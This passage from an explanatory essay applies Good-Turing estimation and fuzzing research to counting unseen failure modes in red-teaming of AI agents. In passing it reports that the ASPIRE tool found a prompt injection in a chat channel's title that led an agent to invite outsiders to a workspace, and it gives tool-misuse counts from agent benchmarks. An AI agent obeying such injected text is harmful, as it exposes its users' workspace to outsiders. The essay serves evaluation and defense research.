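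ASPIRE's count has the same limitation, although its exploring expert reserves a slot in each round for a consequence not yet on its list. It found, for example, an injection in the title of an otherwise empty chat channel that led the agent to invite outsiders to the workspace. A list of message types might well have omitted this attack. But the count still depends on the choice to distinguish attacks by place, method and consequence, and dividing any of the three more finely would have produced a higher count from the same attacks.

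An empty category is also ambiguous. In AgentDyn, ASPIRE triggered harmful use of only 27 of the 63 tools that can change something, compared with 25 of 27 in AgentDojo. The other 36 tools in AgentDyn may be safe, or misusing them may require a longer chain of steps than ASPIRE managed to set up.

### Estimating the kinds nobody has seen

Counts of known kinds can also support an estimate about unknown ones. The Good-Turing rule uses the kinds that turned up exactly once. If $f_1$ is the number of such kinds in a sample of $n$ failures, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about

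$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose a developer collects 200 failures and 12 of them belong to kinds seen only once. The estimated share of further failures that should be of a new kind is then about 6% (12/200). This is because any one of the 200 failures, had it come last, would have been new only if none of the other 199 were of its kind, which is true of 12 of them.

The rule estimates what share of failures belong to unseen kinds, not how many unseen kinds there are. The missing 6% could be a few moderately rare kinds or thousands of extremely rare ones, and the rule doesn't measure how harmful they are.

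*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this rule to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs. Each path through the program counts as a kind. In one example, the estimated chance that the next input would do something new was 7 in a million after 12 hours and 0.8 in a million after a day. This estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes a new vulnerability, because any such input does something new. A tester can therefore estimate the remaining risk even when no vulnerability has been found, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains.

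The rule assumes that every case comes independently from the same source. A weakness-driven curriculum breaks this assumption by choosing cases based on earlier results. Suppose two common kinds each cause 40% of the failures in real use, and 100 rare kinds cause 0.2% each. One developer collects 200 failures at random. Another takes 200 from a curriculum that concentrates on the common kinds and draws only 5% of its failures from the rare ones. The table gives the average results.

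| | Random sample | Curriculum's sample |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds seen exactly once | 27 | 9 |
| Good-Turing estimate | 13% | 4.5% |
| Real share of failures from unseen kinds | 13% | 18% |

The curriculum's sample contains fewer rare kinds, so more of them remain unseen. But it also contains fewer kinds seen exactly once, so the estimated risk is lowest when the search is narrowest.

Targeting also changes what the search will find later. Many modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the program and make small changes to it, so the chance of discovering a particular fault increases as the search goes on. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call the resulting error adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*.

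A program might fail only when an input starts with three particular characters, each with 256 possible values. A random input has about a 1 in 17 million chance of triggering the failure. Once the fuzzer has stored an input with the first two characters right, changing one of the three at random triggers the failure about once in 768 tries. No one could have predicted this jump from the early samples. ACCEL's edited mazes and Rainbow Teaming's rewritten prompts also build on earlier finds, so their early results can also understate what they will find later.

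Böhme and colleagues offer new estimators that account for adaptive bias, but Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* that the bias still prevents accurate estimates of how much of a program a fuzzer can reach. They examine a proposal that the bias is smallest when the number of kinds seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice.

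A curriculum changes the model while searching it for failures, whereas a program stays the same during fuzzing. If training eliminated every kind of failure in the 200-failure sample and changed nothing else, the failure rate would drop by about 94%, but all the remaining failures would be of kinds that weren't in the sample. An estimate made before training therefore can't describe the mix of failures afterwards.

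Developers can avoid most of these problems by freezing the finished model and drawing a separate random sample that plays no part in training. This can be laborious. If 4% of attempts cause a failure, collecting 200 failures takes about 5,000 attempts, and someone has to decide which failures count as the same kind. The estimate applies only to attempts from the same source as the sample. The Good-Turing rule, applied to ordinary games of Go, would correctly have given a tiny chance of a ring attack in the next game, but that estimate would not hold against an attacker that builds rings on purpose.
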